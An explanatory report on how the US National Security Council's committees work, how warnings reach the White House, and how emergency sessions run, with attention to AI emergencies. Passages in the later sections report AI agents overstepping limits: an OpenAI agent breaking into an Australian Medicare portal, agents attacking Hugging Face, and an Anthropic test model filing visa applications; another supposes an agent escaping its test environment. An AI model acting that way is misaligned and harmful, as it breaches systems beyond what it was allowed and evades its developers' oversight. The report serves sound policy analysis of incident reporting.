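# Emergency Meetings of the US National Security Council's Committees on Technology Threats

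## The National Security Council and its committees

The National Security Council (NSC), which Congress created in 1947, advises the President of the United States on national security. The President chairs it, and most of its members are cabinet secretaries. Committees below that level do much of its work. Cabinet members meet without the President as the Principals Committee, their deputies meet as the Deputies Committee, and more junior officials meet in a larger number of Policy Coordination Committees. In a crisis, the White House can convene either of the two senior committees within hours. It has done so over weapons tests and computer intrusions, and may one day have to do so over artificial intelligence (AI).

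*The National Security Council* (Congressional Research Service, 2022) describes three things people in Washington mean by "NSC": the council itself, the White House staff that supports it, and the whole process by which departments debate and reach a decision. A news report that "the NSC" is handling a matter may therefore mean only that a few staff members are working on it.

### What Congress created in 1947

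Before the Second World War, Presidents coordinated foreign and military policy themselves, with whatever advisers they liked. Franklin Roosevelt ran the war in much the same way. Committees of officials from several departments multiplied, but many of them advised his advisers rather than him. In a 2026 article for *The Foreign Service Journal*, Kelly Adams-Smith, a retired diplomat who helped run the council's paperwork and meetings from 2011 to 2013, described two of the failures behind the law that created the council. Members of Congress believed that better sharing of information could have prevented the attack on Pearl Harbor, and Roosevelt had not told his own Vice President, Harry Truman, about the project to build an atomic bomb.

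The council's design came from Ferdinand Eberstadt, a New York lawyer and banker whom Navy Secretary James Forrestal had asked to study how the government should organize itself after World War II. The National Security Act, which Truman signed on 26 July 1947, set up the council, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and a Secretary of Defense over the army, navy and air force. According to the Congressional Research Service, legislators fought mainly over the merger of the armed services and paid the council little attention.

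The first members were the President, the Secretaries of State, Defense, the Army, the Navy and the Air Force, and the head of a board that planned industrial mobilization. Congress has revised the list several times since, as the amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* show. In 1949 it added the Vice President and removed the three service secretaries. It added the Secretary of Energy in 2007, the Secretary of the Treasury in 2017 and the director of the White House pandemic office in 2022. It has never given a seat to an official responsible for computing or AI. It came closest in 2021, when it added the National Cyber Director, the President's chief adviser on cybersecurity, to the officials whom a President may invite to meetings.

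By law the council has four functions. It advises the President on integrating domestic, foreign and military policy, weighs the country's commitments and risks against its military power, recommends policy on matters that several departments share, and coordinates the response to foreign influence campaigns "without assuming operational authority". The council can recommend that a department act, but only the President or an official who already holds the authority can order it to.

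The statute specifies little else. The President presides or picks a member to do so, a civilian executive secretary heads the staff, and the professional staff may not exceed 200 people. The section of law that establishes the council does not provide for a Principals Committee, a Deputies Committee or a National Security Advisor, the presidential aide who runs the system day to day. The advisor does not need Senate confirmation. Adams-Smith calls the legislation "barebones", and its lack of detail suited Presidents with very different working habits. Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, built a strict hierarchy, while John F. Kennedy preferred informality. The committee system took roughly its present shape under George H. W. Bush, according to *The U.S. National Security Council (NSC)*, an explainer from Harvard's Belfer Center.

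Each new President now sets the details in a directive. The current one is the White House's *Organization of the National Security Council and Subcommittees* (2025), or NSPM-1, which Donald Trump signed on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. It revoked the rules Joe Biden had issued four years earlier.

### From working group to President

A question normally goes first to a Policy Coordination Committee, the lowest level of NSC committee. Under NSPM-1, a member of the NSC staff chairs each of these committees, and most of the members are assistant secretaries, who run a department's main bureaus. Each committee covers a country, a region or a topic. Its members gather the facts, write up the options and later check that departments are carrying out what more senior officials decided. They can hand detailed work to subgroups of more junior officials.

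The Principal Deputy National Security Advisor chairs the next committee, the Deputies Committee. The deputies make sure that questions are properly analyzed before they go to cabinet members. They also decide some matters themselves and monitor the working groups below them. The Belfer Center also lists crisis management among their duties, which makes the committee important when time is short.

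The National Security Advisor chairs the Principals Committee, which draws up recommendations for the President. The committee can also issue policy guidance itself if all the voting attendees agree and the matter does not need the President's attention. If they disagree, the question goes to the full council. A secretary who holds a power by law, or by delegation from the President, can use it at this level without going higher.

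The full council sits above its committees. The President chairs its meetings or, when absent, chooses a cabinet-level official to do so. Adams-Smith writes that these meetings are fairly rare in most administrations and usually follow long preparation. Barack Obama held a series of them in 2011 before approving the raid that killed Osama bin Laden.

Options move up through the committees, and decisions come back down. By tradition, officials settle each matter at the lowest level they can and pass up only what they cannot resolve. In early 2026, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon deployed new anti-drone technology without coordinating it, and the Federal Aviation Administration responded by closing the airspace over El Paso, Texas. Adams-Smith, a former insider, argues that a working interagency process could have reconciled the deployment with the aviation agency's safety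 concerns. That claim can't be tested, but assistant secretaries are meant to settle this sort of dispute at the lower levels.

Sensitive matters often go to a smaller group. Under Biden, a "Principals Small Group" or "Deputies Small Group" sometimes met in place of the full committee. According to the Belfer Center, the Trump administration's Signal chat about strikes on the Houthis in Yemen, labeled a "PC small group", probably served the same purpose.

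### Who has a seat

NSPM-1 gives the council eleven members. Seven hold their seats by statute, and Trump added his Chief of Staff, the National Security Advisor, and the heads of the Justice and Interior departments. The table lists the council's members alongside the regular attendees of the Deputies Committee.

| | Full council | Deputies Committee |
|---|---|---|
| White House | President (chair), Vice President, Chief of Staff, National Security Advisor | Principal Deputy National Security Advisor (chair), National Security Advisor to the Vice President |
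| State, Treasury, Defense, Energy | The four secretaries | The four deputy secretaries |
| Justice | Attorney General | Deputy Attorney General |
| Interior | Secretary | No regular seat |
| Pandemic office | Director | No regular seat |
| Advisers without a vote | Director of National Intelligence, CIA Director, Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Principal Deputy National Security Advisor | Deputy Director of National Intelligence, Deputy CIA Director, Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, NSC Executive Secretary |
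| Added for homeland security | Secretary of Homeland Security, Homeland Security Advisor | Deputy Secretary of Homeland Security, Deputy Homeland Security Advisor (chair) |

Several White House lawyers and policy aides also have standing invitations to council meetings, and the deputy director of the budget office has a standing invitation to Deputies Committee meetings.

By law, the Director of National Intelligence and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military officer, serve the National Security Council only as advisers. The Congressional Research Service explains this status as a guard against politicizing what they tell the council. In an AI emergency, much of the evidence about a foreign program would probably come from people who have no vote on the response.

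The Principals Committee has no column in the table because NSPM-1 does not list its voting members. Trump defined it only as a "Cabinet-level" forum and named six officials who regularly attend without a vote: the four advisers to the full council, the Vice President's national security adviser and the Executive Secretary. The National Security Advisor decides which secretaries attend each meeting.

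One title in the table needs a note. In September 2025 Trump gave the Department of Defense a secondary name, the Department of War. Recent directives use it: the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) went to "the Secretary of War". The statute still has "Secretary of Defense", and the seat and the person are the same. (The original Department of War was a different body, which the 1947 Act turned into the Department of the Army.)

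Three officials with a large part in AI policy are missing from the regular lists. One is the Secretary of Commerce, who administers export controls, including those on advanced AI chips. The law firm Akin Gump noted in *President Trump Changes National Security Council to Align with New Priorities* (2025) that Biden's rules listed the post but Trump's do not. The firm expected the National Security Advisor to invite the Secretary when export controls came up.

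The National Cyber Director is also missing, although by law the director advises the council and leads planning for the federal response to major cyberattacks, according to the summary in PolicyRisk's *Title 6, Domestic Security*. Trump picked Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's cyber chief, for the job on 19 November 2026, according to the White House's *President Trump Taps Pentagon Cyber Chief Kirsten Davies as National Cyber Director* (2026).

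The third is the Assistant to the President for Science and Technology, usually called the science adviser. Trump clearly considers AI part of this official's job. In June 2026 he addressed his directive on AI in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), to the science adviser, the National Cyber Director and the main security departments, but not to the Secretary of Commerce.

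Officials who are not on the list can still be invited. The National Security Advisor may ask any senior executive branch official to attend a council meeting, and the chairs of the two committees decide who attends theirs. NSPM-1 requires them to consider both an official's relevance to the subject and the need for secrecy. This should work well enough for a planned meeting on chip exports. It is less likely to work for a meeting called at two hours' notice about a secret intelligence report, because the chair has to remember to invite the science adviser while having strong reasons to limit attendance.

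### The Homeland Security Council

George W. Bush established a second council, the Homeland Security Council, by executive order in October 2001, after the attacks of 11 September, and Congress later wrote it into law. The U.S. Code's *§493. Membership* (2019) lists its statutory members as the President, the Vice President, the Secretary of Homeland Security, the Attorney General, the Secretary of Defense and anyone else the President designates.

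Under NSPM-1, the NSC and the Homeland Security Council share a staff and have almost the same members. When the NSC "convenes as" the Homeland Security Council, the Secretary of Homeland Security and the Homeland Security Advisor join as members. The main change is that the Homeland Security Advisor takes over the agenda and the attendance list from the National Security Advisor, and chairs the Principals Committee when it prepares a homeland matter. The Deputy Homeland Security Advisor does the same for the Deputies Committee.

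The two advisers agree in advance which topics belong to which council. According to Akin Gump, the homeland side has traditionally dealt with counterterrorism, immigration and cybersecurity threats. AI is harder to assign to one council. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of an American AI model (the numbers that make up the trained system and let anyone who has them run it) and used the model to attack hospitals in Ohio, the theft would seem to be a matter for the NSC and the attack one for the Homeland Security Council. NSPM-1 has no rule for topics the advisers have not assigned in advance, so they would have to settle the matter between themselves or ask the President.

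### The rules in December 2026

No public directive had replaced NSPM-1 by early December 2026. The Federation of American Scientists, which collects presidential directives, lists the second-term memoranda up to October 2025, and only NSPM-1 has a title about the council's organization. The entry for NSPM-6 is blank. Presidents can keep such documents secret, so an unpublished amendment may exist.

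The people have changed more than the rules. Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State, had been acting National Security Advisor since the spring of 2025. NewsRadio WFLA's *President Trump Appoints Marco Rubio As National Security Adviser* (2026) reports that Trump gave him the post permanently in September 2026. Only Henry Kissinger, in the 1970s, had previously held both jobs at once. Rubio therefore chairs the Principals Committee while heading one of the departments whose disagreements the chair is supposed to mediate. Adams-Smith objects that nobody in that position can be an honest broker or has time for both jobs. Senior officials have answered that cabinet members who get along need little coordination.

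There has also been turnover one level down. One of the two deputy national security advisers left in May 2026, and Mike Needham, a Rubio aide, moved from the State Department to become a deputy adviser, according to Reuters' *White House to replace National Security Council's Europe chief amid broader shake-up* (2026). The other deputy, Andy Baker, was leaving by August, according to Slattery's *White House national security official to depart administration* (2026). Susie Wiles, who had a seat on the council as Chief of Staff, coordinated the departments' work on AI for about eight months and has since left that post, according to The Information's *White House Moves to Fill 'Void' on AI and Cyber Policy*.

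It is unclear how much the administration uses the committees. An official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2025) described a decision on Syria as a "complete reverse workflow", in which the President said what he wanted and the departments carried it out, with no working group or deputies' meeting beforehand. Reuters reported in June 2026 that most of the council's staff had no part in key decisions, though its sources thought that Rubio's new appointments might restore some of the old influence. Adams-Smith wrote the same year that formal council meetings are rare. She sympathizes with the older system, but the anonymous officials who spoke to reporters described much the same thing. The 1947 Act permits this, since it gives the President a council to consult but does not require him to consult it before he decides.

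## How a warning reaches the White House and who can call a meeting

An emergency session usually starts when someone outside the White House notices a danger. That person might be an analyst reading an intercepted message, an engineer going through a company's logs, or a hospital technician whose screens have gone dark. The report then has to pass through several offices, any of which can delay or drop it, before it reaches one of the four officials who can call a meeting.

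### From the first observer to the Situation Room

Every large security agency runs a watch center, where staff read incoming reports day and night. The State Department's center takes calls from embassies, and the Pentagon's tracks missile launches and attacks on American forces. The CIA and the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, also run watch centers. Companies can report computer intrusions to the FBI or the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian federal networks and advises private operators.

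Early reports tend to be wrong or incomplete, so the watch officer first checks whether a report is true, often by calling the other centers. The officer then alerts the agency's leaders and, if the matter looks serious enough, the White House Situation Room. For the most serious news, such as signs that a war is about to begin, intelligence agencies can send a "CRITIC" message, which they aim to get to the President within ten minutes.

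Kennedy set up the Situation Room in 1961, after the failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs. It is a set of secure conference rooms in the West Wing with a watch center attached. The duty officers, many of them on loan from the intelligence agencies and the military, sort incoming reports, connect secure calls and alert the NSC staff who handle the subject. If something can't wait, they phone the National Security Advisor or a deputy at home, even in the middle of the night, but they have no power to call a meeting.

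This system works best for dangers that watch officers have learned to recognize. A missile launch produces heat that satellites detect, and officers have drilled for it for decades. An AI system that has escaped a company's test environment and is breaking into other computers may look just like a human hacker, and perhaps only its developer can tell the difference. The civilian part of the system is also short-staffed. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, an overview from an organization that places technologists in federal jobs, reported in June 2026 that CISA had lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director.

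### Who can call a meeting

In NSPM-1, Trump gave the power to call a committee together to the officials who chair it: the National Security Advisor and the Principal Deputy in most cases, and the Homeland Security Advisor and that adviser's deputy on homeland matters. (The wording in the White House memorandum is slightly loose here. Trump expressly told only the first pair to "convene" the committees, but he let the homeland advisers delegate that power, so they presumably have it.)

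Any of the four can hand the job to someone else. For instance, the Principal Deputy could let the National Cyber Director run a deputies' meeting about a stolen AI model.

NSPM-1 sets no death toll, level of damage or degree of confidence in the intelligence at which any of the four must call a meeting, and the other members can't force them to. A cabinet secretary can propose an agenda item in advance, on a timetable set by the chair, who decides whether to include it. Only voting attendees can propose items, which excludes the Director of National Intelligence and the CIA Director. A secretary who thinks the minutes of a meeting are wrong can appeal to the White House Chief of Staff, but there is no appeal over the failure to hold a meeting.

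There is a decent case for leaving this to judgment. Officials who wrote a threshold in advance would probably base it on the last crisis, and a low threshold would take up much of the principals' time with false alarms. If the chair is reluctant to call a meeting, a determined secretary can still telephone the President, who can call the full council at any time, or use the department's own legal powers without a meeting. The closest thing to a written trigger is the government's severity scale for cyber incidents, but a high rating activates lower-level coordinating groups rather than the principals.

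An AI-enabled attack is harder to assign because it could fall to either pair. Suppose that hospitals in several states lose their records overnight, and the intruder moves between networks faster than human hackers could. If a foreign intelligence service is behind it, the National Security Advisor has the stronger claim to call the meeting. If the attackers are criminals in Florida, the Homeland Security Advisor has the stronger claim. The intruder could also be an American company's own AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) that has strayed outside a test, in which case there is no foreign power and perhaps no crime. Nobody may know which of these it is for the first few hours, and until the two advisers know, an earlier agreement between them about topics would not settle who should call the meeting.

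Having two pairs is partly a safeguard, since a warning that one adviser ignores may persuade the other. But each adviser may also assume that the other is dealing with the warning. If somebody notices the confusion, a telephone call should clear it up quickly.

### Richard Clarke's request for a meeting

The best-documented example of a chair using this discretion to wait comes from 2001. On 25 January, five days after George W. Bush took office, Richard Clarke sent a memo to Condoleezza Rice, the new National Security Advisor. Clarke ran counterterrorism on the NSC staff and had done the same job under Bill Clinton. He wrote that the government "urgently" needed a principals' review of al-Qaeda, and he attached a strategy for fighting it. According to the 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry that reported in 2004, the principals first met about al-Qaeda on 4 September, 222 days after the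 memo and a week before the September 11 attacks.

Rice responded to the request by sending the subject to the deputies first, as the normal procedure suggests. She wanted a broader strategy that would also cover Afghanistan and Pakistan. The deputies took up the subject at the end of April and were still working on it in the summer. Clarke had also lost some of his access to the principals. Under Clinton he had dealt with them directly on terrorism, but Rice had his interagency group report to the deputies.

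The case is relevant to emergencies even if Clarke was asking for a policy review rather than an emergency session, because the warnings became much more urgent that summer. George Tenet, the CIA director, later told the Commission that "the system was blinking red". On 5 July Clarke brought officials from domestic agencies to the White House to tell them about the threat. The principals did not meet on al-Qaeda for another two months.

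By Clarke's account, Sandy Berger, Rice's predecessor, used the same discretion to gather cabinet-level officials almost every day in December 1999, when intelligence pointed to attacks around the millennium. That threat had an obvious date, and police in Jordan had already arrested a group of plotters, whereas the 2001 reports had no date and many of them seemed to point overseas. Even so, the adviser's personal judgment seems to explain much of the difference between Berger's response and Rice's.

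An earlier meeting might not have saved anyone. Rice told the Commission that an alert customs officer, not a White House meeting, had caught the man who was on his way to bomb Los Angeles airport in 1999. When a commissioner asked Clarke whether adopting all his January proposals at once would have had any chance of preventing the attacks, he said no. The case is therefore good evidence that a chair can put off an urgent request for months without breaking any rule, but it reveals little about how much harm such a delay does.

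Clarke was also unusually well placed because he worked on the NSC staff, knew the system about as well as anyone, and could write to the chair directly. A scientist in the Commerce Department who found something alarming in an AI model would have a much harder time getting a warning to the chair.

### How officials learn about dangerous AI models

The government relies on its intelligence agencies for information about foreign AI. Trump's June 2026 directive on AI in national security, NSPM-11, made the Director of National Intelligence responsible for setting priorities for collecting and analyzing intelligence on other countries' models. According to Horizon, the AI Security Center, a unit of the National Security Agency, is to help willing companies protect their technology, for example by vetting staff and running mock attacks. Reports from these sources can go to the Situation Room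 through the ordinary watch centers.

Warnings about American models are harder to get, because private companies hold the facts. Trump addressed this on 2 June 2026 in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. He gave the Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security departments 60 days to develop classified tests of how well AI models can attack and defend computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the head of CISA and others.

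The same departments had to design a voluntary scheme for developers. A company can ask whether a model it is still building meets the definition. It can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as the operators of power grids or banks. The company and officials can choose those partners together. A company that gives the government access only two days before its partners has still taken part. Trump also specified that the order does not authorize compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

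The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the scheme could miss dangers if large developers stay out, if officials define covered models too narrowly, or if the review is too short. The order leaves that definition to the agencies. In August the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier models but kept the text private, according to *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the framework has any rule for passing an alarming test result upward.

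The order's classified tests are also limited to hacking, so a model that could help someone design a biological virus might do nothing remarkable on them. Dean Ball, a former Trump White House adviser on AI, expects biology to have its own "Mythos moment" soon, according to Horizon. (Mythos is the Anthropic model whose skill at hacking alarmed officials in the spring of 2026.) Many people doubt his prediction, but if he is right, the tests could miss a serious danger.

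The order gives the NSC almost no role. Horizon's overview says it gives none, but Trump did tell Homeland Security to consult the National Security Advisor about directives for protecting civilian federal networks. The part of the order on testing models does not mention the Advisor. If the National Security Agency found that a new model could break into almost anything, its director would presumably tell the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence, and one of them would raise it with the National Security Advisor. A result that dramatic would probably reach the Advisor in an afternoon. Officials are less likely to pass on an ambiguous result, because none of them has clear instructions to do so.

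### The dispute over the Commerce Department's testers

Before the order, the government already had a group of AI testers in the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center has voluntary agreements with developers and has tested models for their usefulness in cyberattacks and biological weapons. It recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. Under the executive order, the center's parent institute is only one of the bodies that the lead departments consult.

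CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute now fills in. The center has stopped publishing its findings on the safety of AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

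CAISSI's staff may no longer answer to the Commerce Department in practice. In October the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to a story in The Information relayed by Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They would report to Michael Kratsios, the science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, then the National Cyber Director. A senior Commerce official said that Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, had himself invited the two men six months earlier to help manage the center. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISSI staff to report informally to one of its offices.

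Critics fear that the White House will soften or hold back findings that the AI industry dislikes. Others think that the center will gain attention, and perhaps money, from being closer to the President. The second group has a point about speed, because Kratsios can take a warning straight to the National Security Advisor, which a scientist at Commerce can't do. But neither Kratsios nor the National Cyber Director can call a meeting of the principals or the deputies without permission from one of the four conveners. The new route is also less reliable. When the center published its results, a worrying report would reach Congress and the newspapers even if officials ignored it. Now a warning has to get past officials who favor light regulation of the industry.

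### Reporting deadlines in state law

No federal statute requires AI companies in general to report dangerous incidents with their models, but California and New York have passed reporting laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter normal deadline of 72 hours.

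These deadlines are of limited use to the White House. The reports go to state officials, and California's office may pass them to the federal government but doesn't have to. The deadlines also start to run only when the company discovers the incident or works out what it was. Under California's definition of a critical safety incident, the theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied the most capable model in the country and nobody had been hurt yet, the developer would not have to report the theft under that part of the law. This rule is poorly suited to national security, because a meeting is most useful before the thief has used the model.

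### How late the AI warnings of 2026 arrived

The clearest record of a late warning comes from Australia, whose government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in November 2026. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from them. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent tried to get non-public data from one Australian health agency and failed. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. The break-in happened early on 19 June in Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States.

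OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. The team found the break-in while reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. On 10 September the team emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tips from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and opened the message about 36 hours after it arrived, then spent several days confirming that the weakness was real. The Prime Minister's office, the national cyber coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the incident nine days after the email.

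News of the break-in took 92 days to reach the Prime Minister's office. Up to 54 days passed before OpenAI recorded the incident, and another 29 before it told anyone in Australia. The last nine passed within the Australian government. A 72-hour deadline running from discovery would have shortened the delay by at most 26 days. It would not have affected the period before discovery, more than half of the total, when OpenAI did not know what its own agent had done.

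Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that collects press reports, reports that OpenAI has said it wanted to finish its investigation and give the agencies a detailed account, and that it should have shared its early findings sooner. Any company's lawyers would probably advise finishing the investigation first, which is a good reason not to let companies decide when to report. Richard Marles, then Australia's acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in September and later said that Altman had not mentioned the breach. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the Australian government made the breach public that month and that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticized OpenAI's response.

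The harm was small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or kept its access. But if a hostile government had stolen the same agent, it would have had 12 weeks inside the portal before anyone in Australia received a warning.

The United States had a milder case of its own. On 8 October 2026 Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. The department had not processed any of them, and the model had not broken into the department's systems. Anthropic had discovered the applications in late September, according to Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. It took no more than about two weeks to report them, compared with OpenAI's month. But the first application was about five months old by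 then, and most of the delay again came before the company noticed.

On 9 October, the White House's AI task force told all AI companies that they "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and that this was "not optional". Curi and colleagues noted that it did not say what would happen to a company that failed to comply. Some developers have begun to set their own rules. In September, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misaligned behavior (conduct that its developers did not intend), along with six more incidents, according to *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026).

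*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, is responsible for building a system through which companies would warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). The task force gave itself 120 days from 15 October to decide how the government should handle AI, so companies may not have a permanent place to send such warnings before mid-February 2027.

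## What happens in an emergency session

Once one of the four conveners calls an emergency meeting, it follows much the same steps as a routine one, only faster. The NSC staff notify the attendees, who gather in the Situation Room or join by secure video. They hear an intelligence briefing, discuss what to do and divide up the work. Afterward, a staff member records their decisions. Trump set no separate procedure for emergencies in NSPM-1, so the chair decides which steps to shorten or skip.

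Presidents keep the records of recent sessions secret. Some of the best public evidence comes from 1989 and 1990, when George H. W. Bush's aides mishandled a coup in Panama and then put the Deputies Committee in charge of managing crises.

### The failed coup in Panama

On 3 October 1989, rebel officers seized General Manuel Noriega, Panama's ruler, whom the US government wanted out of power. Two days earlier their leader, Major Moisés Giroldi, had asked the Americans to block two roads that Noriega's supporters might use to rescue him. American troops moved to do so, but the rescuers took a third road and the coup failed.

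The Los Angeles Times' *Bush Defends Stance in Failed Panama Coup* describes a muddled response in Washington. David Boren, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, said nobody invited the CIA to either of the two important meetings Bush held in the Situation Room that day. He also said White House officials had apparently chosen not to interrupt Bush's talks with the President of Mexico to ask about the third road. Three days later, Bush's press secretary said the troops had had permission to stop Noriega's soldiers, but Defense Secretary Dick Cheney said they had not.

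Time magazine blamed part of the confusion on a lapse in procedure. Bush's aides did not immediately gather senior deputies from State, Defense, the CIA and the NSC to compare information, as the White House had done under Ronald Reagan.

It isn't clear that better coordination would have changed the outcome. Boren thought the coup might have succeeded if Bush had blocked the third road, but Bush said he would make the same decisions again. One of his officials told the newspaper that the administration might have done the right thing but had "stumbled into it".

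Two days after the coup, William Pryce of the NSC staff wrote *Panama Coup Lessons Learned* (1989) for Robert Gates, the deputy national security adviser, listing what had gone wrong. The NSC staff had learned only the day after the coup that a rebel negotiator had spoken to an American general during it. Garbled accounts of that conversation had given Washington contradictory information. The Situation Room staff had often needed to telephone other agencies for news that those agencies should have sent automatically. Pryce wanted more contingency planning, as well as better coordination just below the principals so that the principals would all work from the same facts.

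By December the administration had acted on the first of these points. The chief reform, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Malta Summit*, was to turn Gates's Deputies Committee into a crisis team that would collect information, analyze options and prepare recommendations for Bush and his senior advisers. Bush was coy about this in public. *Bush Hints at Military Move on Noriega*, also in the Los Angeles Times, quotes him telling reporters in October, "We're reviewing the procedures." An American Presidency Project transcript shows that when a reporter asked that month whether he had changed them, he said no.

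When soldiers in the Philippines rebelled in early December, the deputies worked with Vice President Dan Quayle on the American response, according to *Briefing Materials* (Martin, 2000), a timeline for an oral history interview with Gates. The United States invaded Panama on 20 December. Gates convened the deputies at midnight, and they met through the night and most of the next day, according to a statement by the press secretary, Marlin Fitzwater.

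Gates may have mattered more than the new procedure. *The Bush Administration National Security Council* (Daalder and Destler, 2000) records a discussion among nine people who had served under Bush, most of them a level or two below the principals. Arnold Kanter, who had handled defense policy on the NSC staff, suspected that without Gates the committee would have been as "sterile" as the meetings of assistant secretaries. Richard Haass, a colleague, recalled that officials often bypassed the committee after Gates left. If they are right, a later President could copy the 1989 arrangement exactly and benefit much less from it.

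### Calling people together

Notice of a meeting can be very short. On 5 October 1989, the NSC staff told agencies about a deputies' meeting on Panama to be held the next day, according to a record filed with Pryce's memo. NSPM-1 sets no minimum notice period. The chair decides the location, agenda and papers in consultation with the attendees.

The clearest record of a single session is the National Security Council's *Summary of Deputies Committee Meeting on Panama* (1989). The deputies met in the Situation Room at 5 p.m. on 17 October because the embassy in Panama had reported that another coup might be coming. The declassified text lists a dozen officials from the CIA, the State, Defense and Justice departments, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the Vice President's office and the White House. The CIA attended this time, but the meeting was still improvised enough that someone wrote a note on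 the summary asking Pryce what he was going to call it.

Officials who can't reach the White House can join by secure video. In 1989, Deputy Secretary of State Lawrence Eagleburger wanted the deputies to use their new conference television, but Pryce told Gates that neither the principals nor their deputies would "ever feel comfortable with the system". Secure video is now routine, but it helps only if the right people take part. On 11 September 2001, Richard Clarke ran the White House response through a video conference. The 9/11 Commission found that nobody managing the crisis at the Pentagon took part in it during the first hour.

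The same could happen in an AI emergency. The person who knows most about a misbehaving model is probably an engineer at the company that built it, who may have no security clearance or secure terminal. To get that person's knowledge, the chair would have to go through an agency or hold part of the discussion at a lower classification level.

### Briefing, options and legal advice

A session normally opens with an intelligence briefing, but basic facts may still be missing. Gates put a series of questions to the deputies' meeting of 6 October, and Pryce's file includes some of the answers. The rebels had physically held Noriega. To talk to the Americans, a rebel sergeant had left the besieged headquarters by crawling through a hole in the fence, and an officer had left by a route that nobody could identify. Three days after the coup, American officials were still questioning witnesses to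 find out when the rebels had captured Noriega.

In a routine process, the attendees would also receive an options paper that each department has checked. Such a paper is one of the first things dropped when time is short, and it is sometimes dropped even when there is enough time. In April 1989 the deputies asked for a policy paper on Panama. A small team from the NSC staff, the CIA, the Joint Chiefs, the Pentagon and the State Department wrote it, and Roy sent it to Brent Scowcroft, the National Security Advisor, without any agency's formal clearance (Roy 1989, *Panama Policy*).

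By the following January, Noriega had taken refuge with the papal nuncio, the Pope's ambassador in Panama. *DC Meeting on Panama* (Pacelli, 1990) prepared Gates for a meeting at 4.30 p.m. that day. It began by noting that Robert Kimmitt, the State Department's representative, was likely to raise new guidelines for dealing with Noriega in light of the nuncio's latest proposal. A note like this takes an hour or two to prepare and shows the chair what participants will argue about, but it doesn't reveal options that no department has thought of.

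A plan written before the crisis is the better substitute for an options paper. When Bush decided in December to invade Panama, officials could act quickly because the military already had a detailed plan, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'Enough Is Enough,' President Declared*. The Pentagon had refined that plan extensively after the October coup.

Trump's NSPM-1 requires the NSC staff to gather the facts thoroughly, consider "a full range of views and options" and assess the risks and costs of each, with no exception for urgent meetings. The staff cannot do all of that in two hours, so the chair of an emergency meeting will have to break the rule or interpret it loosely.

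Lawyers can work on legal questions while officials plan. At the meeting on 17 October, Gates asked lawyers from State and Defense to work out how the military could legally give weapons to the plotters if the government decided to. The deputies could settle other matters without waiting for the answer. In *Talking Points for Lawyers' Meeting on Panama*, written a week earlier, Rademaker (1989) briefed the White House Counsel for a meeting that afternoon and noted that William Barr of the Justice Department had already begun work on the legal authorities.

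Barr attended the 17 October session with another Justice Department official. Under NSPM-1, the National Security Advisor's legal counsel has a standing invitation to meetings of the full council and the principals but not of the deputies, so the chair of a hurried deputies' meeting would have to remember to invite the counsel.

### Giving out the work

The deputies made several modest decisions on 17 October. If the plotters asked to meet the American military, the embassy's defense attaché and a mid-level officer would go. A general from the Joint Staff would telephone this decision to the acting American commander in the region, and an assistant secretary of state would telephone it to the embassy. Sending the same instruction down two chains of command was sensible because Americans had disagreed about their orders during the coup.

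They also planned for the night ahead. The government's watch centers would share the first news of any meeting with the plotters on a conference call. Each center would then tell its principal, and the principals would decide whether to act that evening. If they needed to act early, each would send an officer to the Situation Room to share information immediately. This directly addressed the problem Pryce had described.

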